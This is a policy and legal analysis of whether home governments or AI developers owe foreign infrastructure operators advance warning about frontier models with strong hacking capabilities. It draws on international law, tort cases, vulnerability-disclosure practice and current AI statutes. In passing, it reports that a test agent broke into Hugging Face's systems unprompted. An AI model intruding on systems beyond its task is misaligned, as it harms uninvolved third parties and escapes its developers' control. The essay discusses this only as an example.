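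In 2021 a second group of experts explained how governments should apply the norms in practice. If a government knows of a wrongful cyber operation on its territory, or another state reports one to it in good faith, it should take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and deal with the operation. The experts did not expect governments to monitor everything that happens on their networks. They also encouraged governments to set up national policies for coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

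The norms are voluntary, and they leave a large gap on AI. A government that passes on a patch has met the norm on software flaws, but no norm covers reporting that a company in its jurisdiction has built a tool that will find many more flaws. The experts wrote the norms for governments that receive reports about particular flaws and attacks, which fairly described the problem in 2015.

### What the government must know

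A home government's strongest defence is ignorance. The International Court of Justice held that a state does not necessarily know about everything on its territory, and that control of the territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because the victim state cannot go in and collect evidence, the court allowed it to rely on inference, provided that the inferences leave no reasonable doubt.

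Proving that Albania knew about the mines took detailed evidence. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the coast, and experts estimated that the minelayers would have needed at least two hours in the area. The judges sent the experts to Albania to test whether look-outs could have missed the minelayers. On a moonless night, observers at a monastery on the shore heard a blacked-out motor boat from 1,800 metres and saw it from 570. This test and Albania's habit of watching the strait closely persuaded the majority that Albania must have known. The journal note *Corfu Channel Case* records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on this part of the judgment.

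In the Mythos case, the US government couldn't plausibly claim that it didn't know about the danger. It had talked to Anthropic about the model and warned its own banks on the day of the announcement. Pre-release testing also gives it a more regular source of information. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced in spring 2026 that it would test models from three more companies before deployment.

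A duty that depends on knowledge rewards governments for not looking, and a government without a testing institute would rarely have anything to report. The Court partly addressed this in 1949, when it held that a state asked to explain an unlawful act on its territory cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. The International Law Commission went further in its articles. It judges risk by what a properly informed observer would have recognised, and it wants states to keep looking for activities that carry such a risk. If that part of the articles is customary law, a home government must test frontier models or require someone else to do so. Its status as custom is much less certain than that of the basic no-harm rule.

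A rule based on territory also exempts governments that are well informed about a model developed elsewhere. Britain tested the American model GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and was among the governments that knew most about it, but under such a rule it owed foreign operators no warning.

### A capability is not a known minefield

On this objection, a frontier model differs from a minefield, which has a location and goes off when a ship touches it. A model on a server in Virginia harms nobody until a person decides to attack with it or an agent acts in unintended ways, and the government that knows about the model does not know who will use it, against whom or when. Saying that Washington must warn the world about Mythos is therefore like saying that it must do so for every improvement in lock-picking tools.

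The Commission's commentary supports the objection. According to the commentary, stockpiling weapons does not mean that somebody will use them in war. A stockpile counts as a hazardous activity only because it could explode by accident.

Supporters of this view reply that a notice under the articles need not name the attacker or the date, because it concerns risk, which the Commission defines to include a small chance of disaster as well as a large chance of significant harm. Misuse was also easy to foresee. Just Security reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations in 2025, with a handful of successes, and that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Marques, a legal researcher writing in March 2026 about states' own AI-enabled cyber operations, argues that a state cannot easily call harm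 unforeseeable when hostile actors have exploited weaknesses that specialists already knew about. He does not extend this to private companies' models, but the argument applies to them fairly well, because a government that has read a model's test results knows what an attacker could do with it.

This reply shows that a government should have foreseen the danger, but not that a model's general capability is comparable to a minefield. Whether a government owes a warning therefore depends on the kind of warning. Particular flaws are much closer to mines, because each one sits in a known program and threatens any organisation running it. The thousands of unpatched flaws Anthropic has found closely resemble a minefield, and a home government that learned of one in, say, the control software of foreign water works would be close to Albania's position.

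Even here, state practice is against the claim. Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days for their own use, and the United States has published the procedure its officials use to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Governments that believed they had a legal duty to report every dangerous flaw would not openly run such a procedure.

The dispute matters less than it seems for capability warnings, because they take so little effort to give. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries jointly warned that frontier models were transforming attack and defence within "months, not years". This general warning came two months after Mythos, and the agencies did not say that any law required it.

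### Private companies and foreign attackers

Albania would have been responsible even if private smugglers had laid the mines. A state's duty over its territory covers what private people do there, and most of the older cases on the no-harm rule involve companies. The International Law Commission cites the 1986 Sandoz accident, when chemicals from a Swiss drug maker polluted the Rhine downstream in Germany. The Swiss government accepted that it had failed in due diligence by not regulating its pharmaceutical industry well enough.

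An older case, from the US Civil War, has the most bearing on American AI companies. A British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that raided the Union's merchant fleet for the Confederacy. The United States claimed compensation, arguing that a neutral country had to use active vigilance and every means in its power. Britain answered that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. By the Commission's account, the arbitrators leaned towards the American definition in 1872. They criticised Britain for thinking that it only had to use the powers its existing laws gave it, when it should have strengthened those laws.

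A home government therefore can't defend itself by saying that no statute lets it demand a developer's test results, because it would have to pass one. Some AI statutes and company pledges already oblige developers to share information, but these are part of the argument that developers themselves owe the warning.

Geography is the harder problem, because a thief in one country can use a model hosted in a second to rob a bank in a third. If the model is closed and runs on American servers, every step of the attack passes through American territory, which gives the home government's duty a territorial basis. But once an attacker downloads an open-weight model, they can run it anywhere, and the home government controls neither the machine nor the person using it. The publication was the only step that took place on its territory, so it could give notice only before release. The territorial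 argument is therefore weakest after the release of open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

### The limit to physical consequences

The 2001 articles cover activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission meant that the harm has to follow from the nature of the activity by a law of nature, and that an "intervening policy decision" breaks the link. An attack on a bank's ledgers has no physical effect, and although an attack on a power station does, someone first has to choose to carry it out.

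There are two replies. First, the Commission adopted the limit for convenience, to keep the text manageable by excluding damage from states' monetary and social policies, and it added an article preserving states' obligations under other treaties and custom. The limit does not define how far the underlying no-harm rule reaches. Second, in Corfu Channel the court referred to acts contrary to other states' rights and set no physical test.

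The other reply is narrower but works better for accidents. The stockpile in the Commission's example becomes a hazardous activity because it can explode without anyone deciding to use the weapons. Nobody decided that OpenAI's test agent should break into Hugging Face, so that incident looks much more like an exploding depot than a war. If the same thing happened to a foreign power company and caused a blackout, the harm would be physical and would follow from the activity without any intervening human choice. A lawyer could fairly easily argue that the articles cover that case, though they still wouldn't cover misuse by criminals.

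### Does due diligence bind states online?

All of this assumes that the duty of due diligence applies in cyberspace, and governments disagree about that. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Estonia have each said in official statements that states must exercise due diligence over harmful cyber activity from their territory. The Dutch government treats this as an obligation in its own right, so breaching it is a wrongful act. It acknowledged in 2019 that not every country agreed.

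The United States, the country that matters most here, is among the sceptics. In a 2021 paper for the UN, it said it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation under international law. Britain said the same year that states' choice to write due diligence into a voluntary norm showed that practice had not yet produced a binding rule. New Zealand was not yet convinced that a cyber-specific duty had emerged. Israel's deputy attorney general argued that cyberspace differs from the settings where the duty developed, and that the help states give each other online is voluntary.

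The Tallinn Manual is the most influential private study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under Rule 6 of the 2017 edition, a state must exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them, even if the harm is not physical. But the manual rejects a general duty to take preventive measures. On its reading, a state must act only once an operation is under way or somebody has taken material steps towards one.

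Even governments and scholars who accept that due diligence applies online do not necessarily accept a duty to warn before release. Under the Tallinn Manual's reading, a home government that learned of an attack on a foreign hospital launched from servers on its soil would have to use feasible means to stop it, which might include warning the hospital. A company's release of a capable model would not trigger the rule because the company has not attacked anyone.

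Supporters of this view reply that the sceptics have the burden of proof the wrong way round, because Corfu Channel states a general principle and nobody has to prove a new custom for each new technology. This reply is weaker against the American position than against the British or New Zealand one, because the United States questioned the general obligation itself in its paper, as well as its use online. Kurosaki notes that states do not make custom by majority vote, and that the practice of states whose interests a rule specially affects carries particular weight. For frontier models, those states are the United States and China. A rule requiring warnings to other countries about new models is weak if the main home government rejects it, however many other states accept it.

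Governments may come to support a duty to warn if it serves their interests. Writing on the related question of whether intrusions into foreign networks breach sovereignty, Kurosaki argues that the United States and Britain kept the law loose to leave room for their own spying and now find that it leaves their AI laboratories exposed. Something similar could happen with warnings. Once Chinese open-weight models can break into American utilities, the United States will have a reason to want a rule that requires China to give warning.

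### The UN process and the Manchester Compact

Diplomats discuss the matter in two places, and neither has taken charge of warnings about AI models. The Global Mechanism, the UN's permanent forum on security in the use of information technology, began work in 2026 and inherited the 2015 norms. According to Kurosaki, the United States opposed giving it a dedicated group on international law, the natural place for an argument about due diligence.

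The other forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened its first meeting in Geneva in July and complained that developers were running an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). A UN scientific panel reports to the Dialogue, which is due to meet next in New York in 2027. Neither forum tends to cover attacks with civilian AI. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) found in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* that negotiators of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy, largely left out how people could turn civilian AI into weapons.

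At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres urged governments to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks under independent oversight. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate them, and that companies must be accountable for what they build (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

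His proposal would help foreign operators mainly through the incident reports. Common evaluation methods would also help, since two governments cannot agree that a model needs a warning if they measure it differently. But neither speech, as Xinhua reported them, included a duty to notify other states before release. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so the deadline will fall under his successor.

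A week after Barbados, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he wants to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Under the second of its four guardrails, governments and the public would learn about the risks, and developers would be open about what they know and report incidents quickly (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). The other three concern human control of AI, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology out of the hands of bad actors.

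The second guardrail comes closer to a cross-border warning than anything else G20 governments have proposed this winter. But its wording leaves open the questions that matter to a water works abroad: whether "governments" includes foreign ones, whether they learn before or after release, and whether anyone must pass the news to operators. The active duty falls on developers. Burnham's offer to open AISI's expertise to other countries may do more good sooner, since a government without a testing institute could then get an assessment from someone other than the company selling the model.

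Britain has put this agreement ahead of an AI law of its own, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). The agreement could take a long time to reach. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

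### What would settle it

A treaty would be the cleanest solution. Governments can move quickly after a shock, as they did when they adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl explosion. Negotiators could borrow that convention's round-the-clock contact points and adapt the short list of questions in the International Health Regulations, asking about test results instead of symptoms. The treaty could require notice within a day if a model takes over a defended network without help. It would not be difficult to draft, but it would be of little use without the United States and China. The nuclear convention had the advantage that the Soviet Union had just suffered the accident itself.

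The Court can rule against a state only if that state accepts its jurisdiction. Britain and Albania went before it by special agreement, after the Security Council recommended doing so. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and China does not accept it either, so neither is likely to face such a case without agreeing to it. The General Assembly could instead request an advisory opinion, which takes only a vote. It requested one on climate change in March 2023, and in July 2025 the judges answered that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers the climate and obliges states to regulate private emitters. A similar opinion on cyberspace would not be binding, but it would make the American position much harder to defend. It would also take more than two years, which is a long time at the pace AISI has measured.

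The remaining route is state practice, which is how most customary law comes about. Governments would have to warn each other regularly and say that they do so because the law requires it. In the 2026 record, governments gave some warnings but never said the law required them. Bessent's promise to Japan was a favour between allies, and Germany's central bank argued for access partly on grounds of fair competition. If Berlin had sent Washington a note in April citing Corfu Channel and demanding a risk assessment, Washington would have had to comply, refuse or explain why the judgment did not apply. Other governments would have learned more about the law from any of those responses than they did from all the requests for access.

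## The view that developers owe the warning themselves

Some people would place the duty to warn on the developer, because a home government learns about a new model mostly from the company that built it. Anthropic held the first test results for Claude Mythos Preview and chose who saw them. It could have written to a computer emergency response team in Nairobi or Lima without waiting for diplomats to settle whether due diligence applies online.

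Developers accept a weaker version of this view. In its cybersecurity action plan of April 2026, OpenAI wrote that AI's new level of capability "creates a new responsibility" to pair the technology with clear rules, safety practices and broad access for defenders, including critical infrastructure operators. That is not a promise to warn operators who are not customers.

### Why the developer

The argument starts from the claim that developers create the danger. A flaw in a hospital's file server may have gone unnoticed for ten years because finding it would have taken a rare expert several weeks. A model that can find it in an afternoon puts the hospital at much greater risk, although nobody has touched the server. The company that built the model caused that increase in risk and earns money from the model.

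Several parties can owe a warning about the same danger, so a developer can owe one even though, as critics point out, the software maker wrote the flaw and a criminal exploits it. Their point that rivals will soon build something similar is harder to answer. Open-weight models follow within months, so the hospital will face the danger even if Anthropic never sells Mythos to anyone. Still, a developer that knows the danger is coming anyway has more reason to speak up, because staying silent won't protect anyone for long.

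The developer is also usually the first to know, because companies test models for dangerous abilities during training. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) imagined a company discovering partway through a training run that its model could independently find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. They also noted that new abilities can go undetected for some time, and that outside testers and independent researchers find some of them.

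Some kinds of warning take more work or money than others. A capability warning takes little more than a letter or a meeting. In April 2026, OpenAI spent about a week briefing US agencies, state governments and Five Eyes allies on its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Vulnerability warnings take more work because somebody has to check each flaw before reporting it to the software's maker. Early access is expensive. Anthropic committed $100 million to help its partners strengthen their systems, according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*.

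O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and found that companies fear leaks of trade secrets, damage to their reputation and trouble with regulators if they report what their models can do. Companies also hesitate to share test results with each other because they are unsure whether competition law allows it. Most of these worries are about what a warning would contain, so a standard form that leaves out the model's design and training methods would ease them. The moral case is therefore strong for capability warnings, which place little burden on companies and can go to everyone, but much weaker for early access, which would require a company to support thousands of organisations it has never dealt with.

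### The duty to warn in tort law

Tort law, which lets people claim damages for wrongs that others do them, has a well-known rule on warning strangers that comes from a murder in California. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

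In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that when a therapist recognises, or by the standards of the profession should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim or telling the police. Courts don't normally hold people responsible for failing to prevent other people's crimes, but the judges made an exception because of the therapist's relationship with the patient.

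The developer of a closed model has a somewhat similar relationship with its customers. It runs the model on servers it controls, can see what customers ask for and can cut them off. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't see what they ask for or cut them off.

The larger difficulty is that there is no identifiable victim. Four years after Tarasoff, the same court decided *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a violent young offender who had said he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the neighbours, because the offender had not threatened anyone in particular and a general warning would have done little good.

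Before a release, foreign operators are in much the same position as the children in that neighbourhood. Anthropic knew that Mythos could help somebody attack a power company somewhere, but not who would attack or which company. A foreign power company that sued over the missing warning would probably lose under Thompson. Its best argument would be that the court's practical reasoning fits its case badly. A power company can strengthen its defences after a warning, whereas parents can do little after being told that an unnamed offender is nearby. The developer would also have far fewer people to contact than the county, because it could warn operators through the more than 130 national CERTs that governments have set up.

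A duty to warn can cover a group more easily in American product liability law. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a private codification that many courts follow, a seller may have to give a warning even after the sale if it should know of a substantial risk, it can identify people who are probably unaware of the risk, it can reach them in a way that lets them act, and the risk is large enough to justify the effort. The seller need not know anyone's name. A notice to national CERTs would meet most of these conditions. But the rule was written for products that hurt people when they fail, and a court might not treat harm from a customer's crime the same way. U.S. judges can also dismiss a foreigner's claim if they think it should be heard in the country where the harm happened.

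Tarasoff fits better once an attack has begun. After OpenAI's test agent ran code on Hugging Face's systems, the victim was a company that could be identified and contacted. Victims can also be identified when a developer sees a customer attacking particular organisations. Anthropic said that it had notified the affected organisations after discovering the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that used Claude Code.

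### How a flaw travels from finder to operator

People who want developers to give warnings usually start from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the process security teams already use to handle software flaws. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a pump controller that a German company makes and a Kenyan waterworks uses.

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the German maker. Large makers have a team that receives such reports.
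2. If the maker does not answer, or if the flaw affects several makers, the researcher can go to a coordinating CERT. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It checks the report and may decline it, for example because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy.
3. CERT/CC contacts the maker and starts an embargo, typically of 45 days from its first attempt at contact. The maker writes and tests a patch. Other companies that build the same component into their products receive it privately where possible.
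4. The coordinator may bring in CERTs abroad, which can prepare operators in their own countries.
5. On the agreed date the maker, the researcher and the CERT publish their notices. A shared reference number, the CVE number, lets operators everywhere look up the flaw and install the patch.

The routine relies on cooperation. CERT/CC lets the person who reported the flaw publish it at any time. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to alert downstream companies and then publishes the flaw. It may publish early if there is significant evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

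According to CERT/CC's *Coordinator*, a national CERT often has some responsibility for coordinating the response to flaws across its country's critical infrastructure, which makes it the natural link to the Kenyan water works. But the water works usually hears about a flaw on publication day, when attackers do. The embargo before publication is meant to give the makers time to write a patch. Anyone who cites coordinated disclosure as a model for warning operators early is asking for something it seldom does.

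When a CERT does receive details during an embargo, a label determines what it may do with them. The Traffic Light Protocol, maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association of such teams, has four labels:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know |
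| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

The AMBER label matters most for foreign operators. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* counts the organisations that a national team serves as its clients, so the Kenyan CERT could pass an AMBER notice to the water works. If the source chose the stricter AMBER+STRICT, the CERT could not share the notice outside its own organisation, and if it chose RED, the person who received the notice could not share it with anyone else. A developer that used either of these stricter labels could truthfully say it had told Kenya even though no operator there had received the warning. Recipients follow the labels on trust, and local law overrides them. China, for instance, requires software makers to report flaws to its government within two days.

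### When many makers share a flaw

FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) covers flaws that affect many companies at once. FIRST recommends that companies get to know their counterparts before a problem arises, and that the CERTs involved choose a lead from among themselves. It also recommends a "reasonable embargo period" but doesn't specify the length.

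Its examples show what happens when nobody passes on news of a flaw. In 1999 one program became the first to counter a weakness in the internet's address system, and public mailing lists discussed the remedy. Many other programs lacked it until 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack. A different flaw, which researchers later named httpoxy, was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered several times. Nobody checked widely which products it affected until 2016, after attackers had begun to use it, and fourteen CVE numbers followed. In both cases nobody had the job of working out who else needed to know, though no government or company had set out to hide the problem.

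FIRST also describes a form of notice that comes close to a capability warning. A maker or researcher announces that a flaw exists, how bad it could be and when details will follow, without revealing how to exploit it. In April 2016 the team behind OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, announced that fixes for several serious flaws would arrive in five days, which gave operators time to find the affected machines and schedule staff. Oracle gives similar notice before its quarterly patches. This kind of notice is common when a flaw affects so many companies that secrecy would be hard to keep, and it reaches every country at the same time.

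FIRST's ethics code for response teams goes further than these procedures. Under the code, a team member with information that could affect others' security has "a duty to inform relevant parties or others who can help", with due regard for confidentiality and the law. The code's duties are strong recommendations that a member may set aside for good reasons, and a national team may pass information to a counterpart with authority in another country. The code does not bind AI companies unless their security staff belong to such teams, but it shows that the profession these companies increasingly work alongside regards warning outsiders as part of the job.

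### A clearing house for capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues applied this routine to AI in June 2024. Their term "dual-use capability" covers abilities that could seriously threaten security or public safety, such as finding and exploiting flaws automatically or helping someone make a biological weapon, even if they are also useful for defence. Under the proposal, finders discover the capability, a coordinator receives and sorts the reports, and defenders act on them. The proposal would have Congress require the developers of the most advanced models to report.

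They imagine a leading developer finding that an unreleased model is much better than earlier models at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to a government coordinator, which passes the report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then work with the developer to find and patch flaws in several sectors. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks on American infrastructure achieve almost nothing.

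A report would contain the test results, the measures taken to reduce the danger and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which a thief could use to build a copy. O'Brien and colleagues also want agreed thresholds, so that company staff know what to report and officials know when to escalate.

In the shorter memo *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon and colleagues estimate that the office would cost $8 million in its first year, enough for 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They would house it in the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, which at the time received mandatory reports from developers under President Biden's executive order on AI. The Trump administration has since rescinded that order, so Congress would have to create the reporting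 duty from scratch.

Warning operators about a model's capabilities appears to have an advantage over reporting flaws one by one. Mythos Preview alone found far more flaws than a coordinating CERT could check by hand. Only five to ten companies would produce most of the capability reports, and one report can prepare operators for thousands of flaws that nobody has yet described.

In the imagined case, however, every agency is American and so is the infrastructure that becomes safer, even though O'Brien and colleagues state that an attacker could use the model against infrastructure "throughout the US and other nations". They acknowledge this gap, leave reporting systems in China and Britain for later work, and list cross-border sharing as an open question. They suggest that a government receiving a report might pass it to affected governments, either individually or through groups such as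 the Five Eyes, but their proposal doesn't require this.

### What a cross-border version would add

A version for foreign operators would need more recipients. Each country would name one office, the simplest choice being its national CERT, and the developer or the American coordinator would send every office the same short notice. A country without the staff to assess the notice could ask a testing institute in another country for help. Each office would then have to pass the main points on to operators.

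Developers would also need to split the warning into two parts. A general notice that a model can take over a defended network could carry a CLEAR or GREEN label. Detailed test results, including how testers got the best performance out of the model, could go to national CERTs under AMBER, with limits on what the CERTs pass on. Lawyers would have to check the arrangement against competition, trade-secret and privacy law in each country, a problem O'Brien and colleagues raise for sharing inside the United States.

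The main conflict is over secrecy. O'Brien and colleagues want to give defenders as much time as possible by keeping the capability from adversaries, so they would tell only those who need to know. If developers tell every country's CERT, the news will get out. In 2024, when O'Brien and colleagues judged that existing models posed no immediate danger of this kind, keeping a sudden leap in capability secret would have been valuable. Since April 2026 it has been less valuable, because every serious attacker already expects each new frontier model to be better at hacking than the last. The argument for limiting who receives a capability warning is therefore much weaker, though it still holds for the detailed results.

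### Who should get the model early

Early access raises a different question, because somebody has to choose. Aspen Digital published a proposal in 2026 by four employees of Comcast, the American cable and internet company, who argue that developers should not make that choice alone. They call their scheme Responsible Advanced Access and model it on coordinated disclosure. The rules would be public even though the technical findings stayed private, and they would answer five questions:

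- Who is eligible, and how does an organisation apply?
- What must participants do in return, such as handling the model securely and sharing what they learn?
- In what order do organisations get access, so that findings do not pile up faster than anyone can fix them?
- Who convenes and coordinates the process?
- Who writes the rules on misuse and enforces them?

Comcast's staff are not neutral, because such a scheme would probably favour the company's networks, but their complaint fairly describes the spring of 2026. When access is opaque, organisations that miss out cannot tell whether the developer judged them low-risk, overlooked them or knew them less well, and those with access gain an advantage over competitors. German bankers made much the same complaint about Mythos.

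Anthropic did reasonably well on two of the five questions, order and what it expected of partners. But nobody outside the company convened the process, and no published rules covered the White House's reported intervention.

As written, the proposal would not have helped foreign operators much. Organisations would qualify if their failure would harm national security, the economy or public safety, and every coordinating body the Comcast employees suggest is American. A cross-border version would have to specify which countries' economies count. Anthropic's measure, the number of people an attack would affect, favours large countries. Ranking operators by the share of their country's population that depends on them would include a small country's only power company.

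### Where capabilities differ from flaws

Coordinated disclosure starts with telling whoever made the flawed software. A dangerous capability threatens all the software that the model can attack, so no single recipient could fix the problem. CERTs have handled a similar problem with flaws in shared components that hundreds of companies used, by giving one coordinator the job of finding the other affected companies. For a capability, the list of national CERTs could serve the same purpose.

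A more serious problem is that no patch exists for a capability. Installing a patch closes a particular flaw, but an operator warned about a capability can only improve its general defences, and it may not know when it has done enough. The developer can do something more specific by delaying release, strengthening safeguards or restricting who may use the model. A good notice would therefore describe what the developer has done, since an operator with limited staff needs to know whether attackers will have the capability next week or in six months. CERTs face a similar problem when a maker has gone out of business and nobody will write a patch, so they publish what users can do instead.

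An embargo on a software flaw ends when the patch is ready or the deadline passes, but an embargo on a capability has no such end point because operators are never finished preparing. A developer that waited until they were ready would never release the model or never tell the public. If the embargo ended on the release date, a company under commercial pressure would set that date to suit itself and could move it forward. A rule could instead require general notice to CERTs a fixed number of days before release, or sooner if the model escapes, someone steals it or a rival publishes something similar. The OpenSSL team gave five days, which was enough to find machines and arrange staff. Operators who need to replace old equipment would need months, and no developer is likely to wait that long.

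The missing patch weakens the analogy more than the other two differences do. Makers cooperate with coordinated disclosure because it ends with a fix and a date on which everyone is safer. A developer that warns of a model's capability gets questions from many governments and no comparable benefit, so it is much less likely to keep giving warnings voluntarily.

### What present rules require

Several laws already make developers report on dangerous models. Almost all the reports go to the authorities of the place that passed the law.

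Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches a computing threshold for "systemic risk", or after it becomes clear that it will. The notice can come before release, but it covers the computing power used in training and need not describe what the model can do. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Just Security criticised the Act for leaving unclear how much a developer must reduce a risk.

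The EU's Code of Practice adds some detail for developers that choose to sign it. Its Safety and Security chapter lists cyber attacks among the risks that signatories must always assess. They send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. If a model contributes to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, they must send a first report within two days. Neither report goes to operators. The Act does let the Commission share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements, so officials could legally send this information outside the EU.

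California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The largest developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients.

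SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow on hacking. It covers a cyber attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight and that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. An attack on a foreign hospital in which a criminal directs the model step by step would probably fall outside it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a state office. Neither law lets regulators stop a release, as Just Security points out.

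Foreign operators can read the published reports, but a developer may publish them on the day of release, which gives a water utility in Kenya no more notice than an attacker gets.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a duty towards operators. Since 11 September 2026, a company that sells software or connected devices in the EU has had to report any flaw in them that attackers are actively using. It must send an early warning to a designated CERT and to ENISA within 24 hours, send fuller details within 72 hours, and inform the affected users. The CERT normally passes the report to its counterparts in the EU countries where the product is on sale. The duty covers only the company's own products, so an AI developer that discovers a flaw in someone else's pump controller does not have to report it under these rules. Even the controller's maker has to report the flaw only once attackers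 are using it.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

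| Rule | Who must hear | When | Foreign operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission; national authorities where appropriate | Two weeks after reaching the threshold; incidents without undue delay | Not named |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | AI Office | By market release; two days for serious disruption of infrastructure | Not named |
| California SB 53 | The public; state emergency office | At release; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Can read the public report |
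| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | State office | Incidents within 72 hours | Not named |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An EU CERT and ENISA; affected users | 24 hours after learning that attackers are using a flaw | Covered only as users of the product |
| Paris Call (voluntary) | Signatories promise to share alerts | No deadline | No right to an alert |

None of these rules requires a developer to warn a foreign operator or its CERT about a dangerous model before release. Supporters of such a duty are therefore arguing mostly for a new law, and they can't accuse Anthropic of breaking an existing one by leaving Kenya out.

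### A statute or contract that names the recipients

The EU could write such a law most easily. Its AI Act already applies to developers from any country that sell there, and the AI Office already receives the model reports. An amendment could require developers to send a short version to every EU country's CERT a fixed number of days before release, and to CERTs elsewhere that ask for it. Two weeks would let operators put staff on call and check their backups without delaying a model for long. But a developer could respond by keeping the model off the European market, as companies have sometimes done with new AI features, and the law would then not require it to warn anyone, inside or outside the EU.

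California has more direct power, since OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. The state could add foreign CERTs to the recipients of SB 53 reports with a few lines of legislation, but defending the change in federal court would be harder. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law on trade with Burma because it got in the way of federal policy towards that country. A federal administration that wanted to control who hears about American models could make a similar argument against California. A requirement passed by Congress would avoid this problem.

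Contracts could require warnings without any new legislation. OpenAI now lets approved security companies build GPT-5.5 into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Its contracts with these companies could require OpenAI to notify them before it releases a stronger model, and require them to pass the notice on to their customers in any country. Governments that buy AI services could also require advance notice to their national CERT. Governments that are large customers can insist on this today, and smaller ones could buy together to gain bargaining power.

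A contract protects only those it covers, so the Kenyan water works would be protected only if its government or its security supplier had signed one. A CERT named in the contract, however, would not have to persuade a judge that the developer should have known whom to warn, which the family in Thompson could not do.

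## The view that only trusted partners should be warned

Some people think no developer should send a notice to every national CERT, because that means trusting more than 130 offices to keep it from attackers. They think whoever learns of a danger should first tell those who can fix it and keep it secret, then tell others as the fixes go out. A hospital in Lyon would hear later than a software maker in California, but by then it would have a patch to install. Of the four positions, this one comes closest to what Anthropic and the US government did in 2026.

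### The case for a short list

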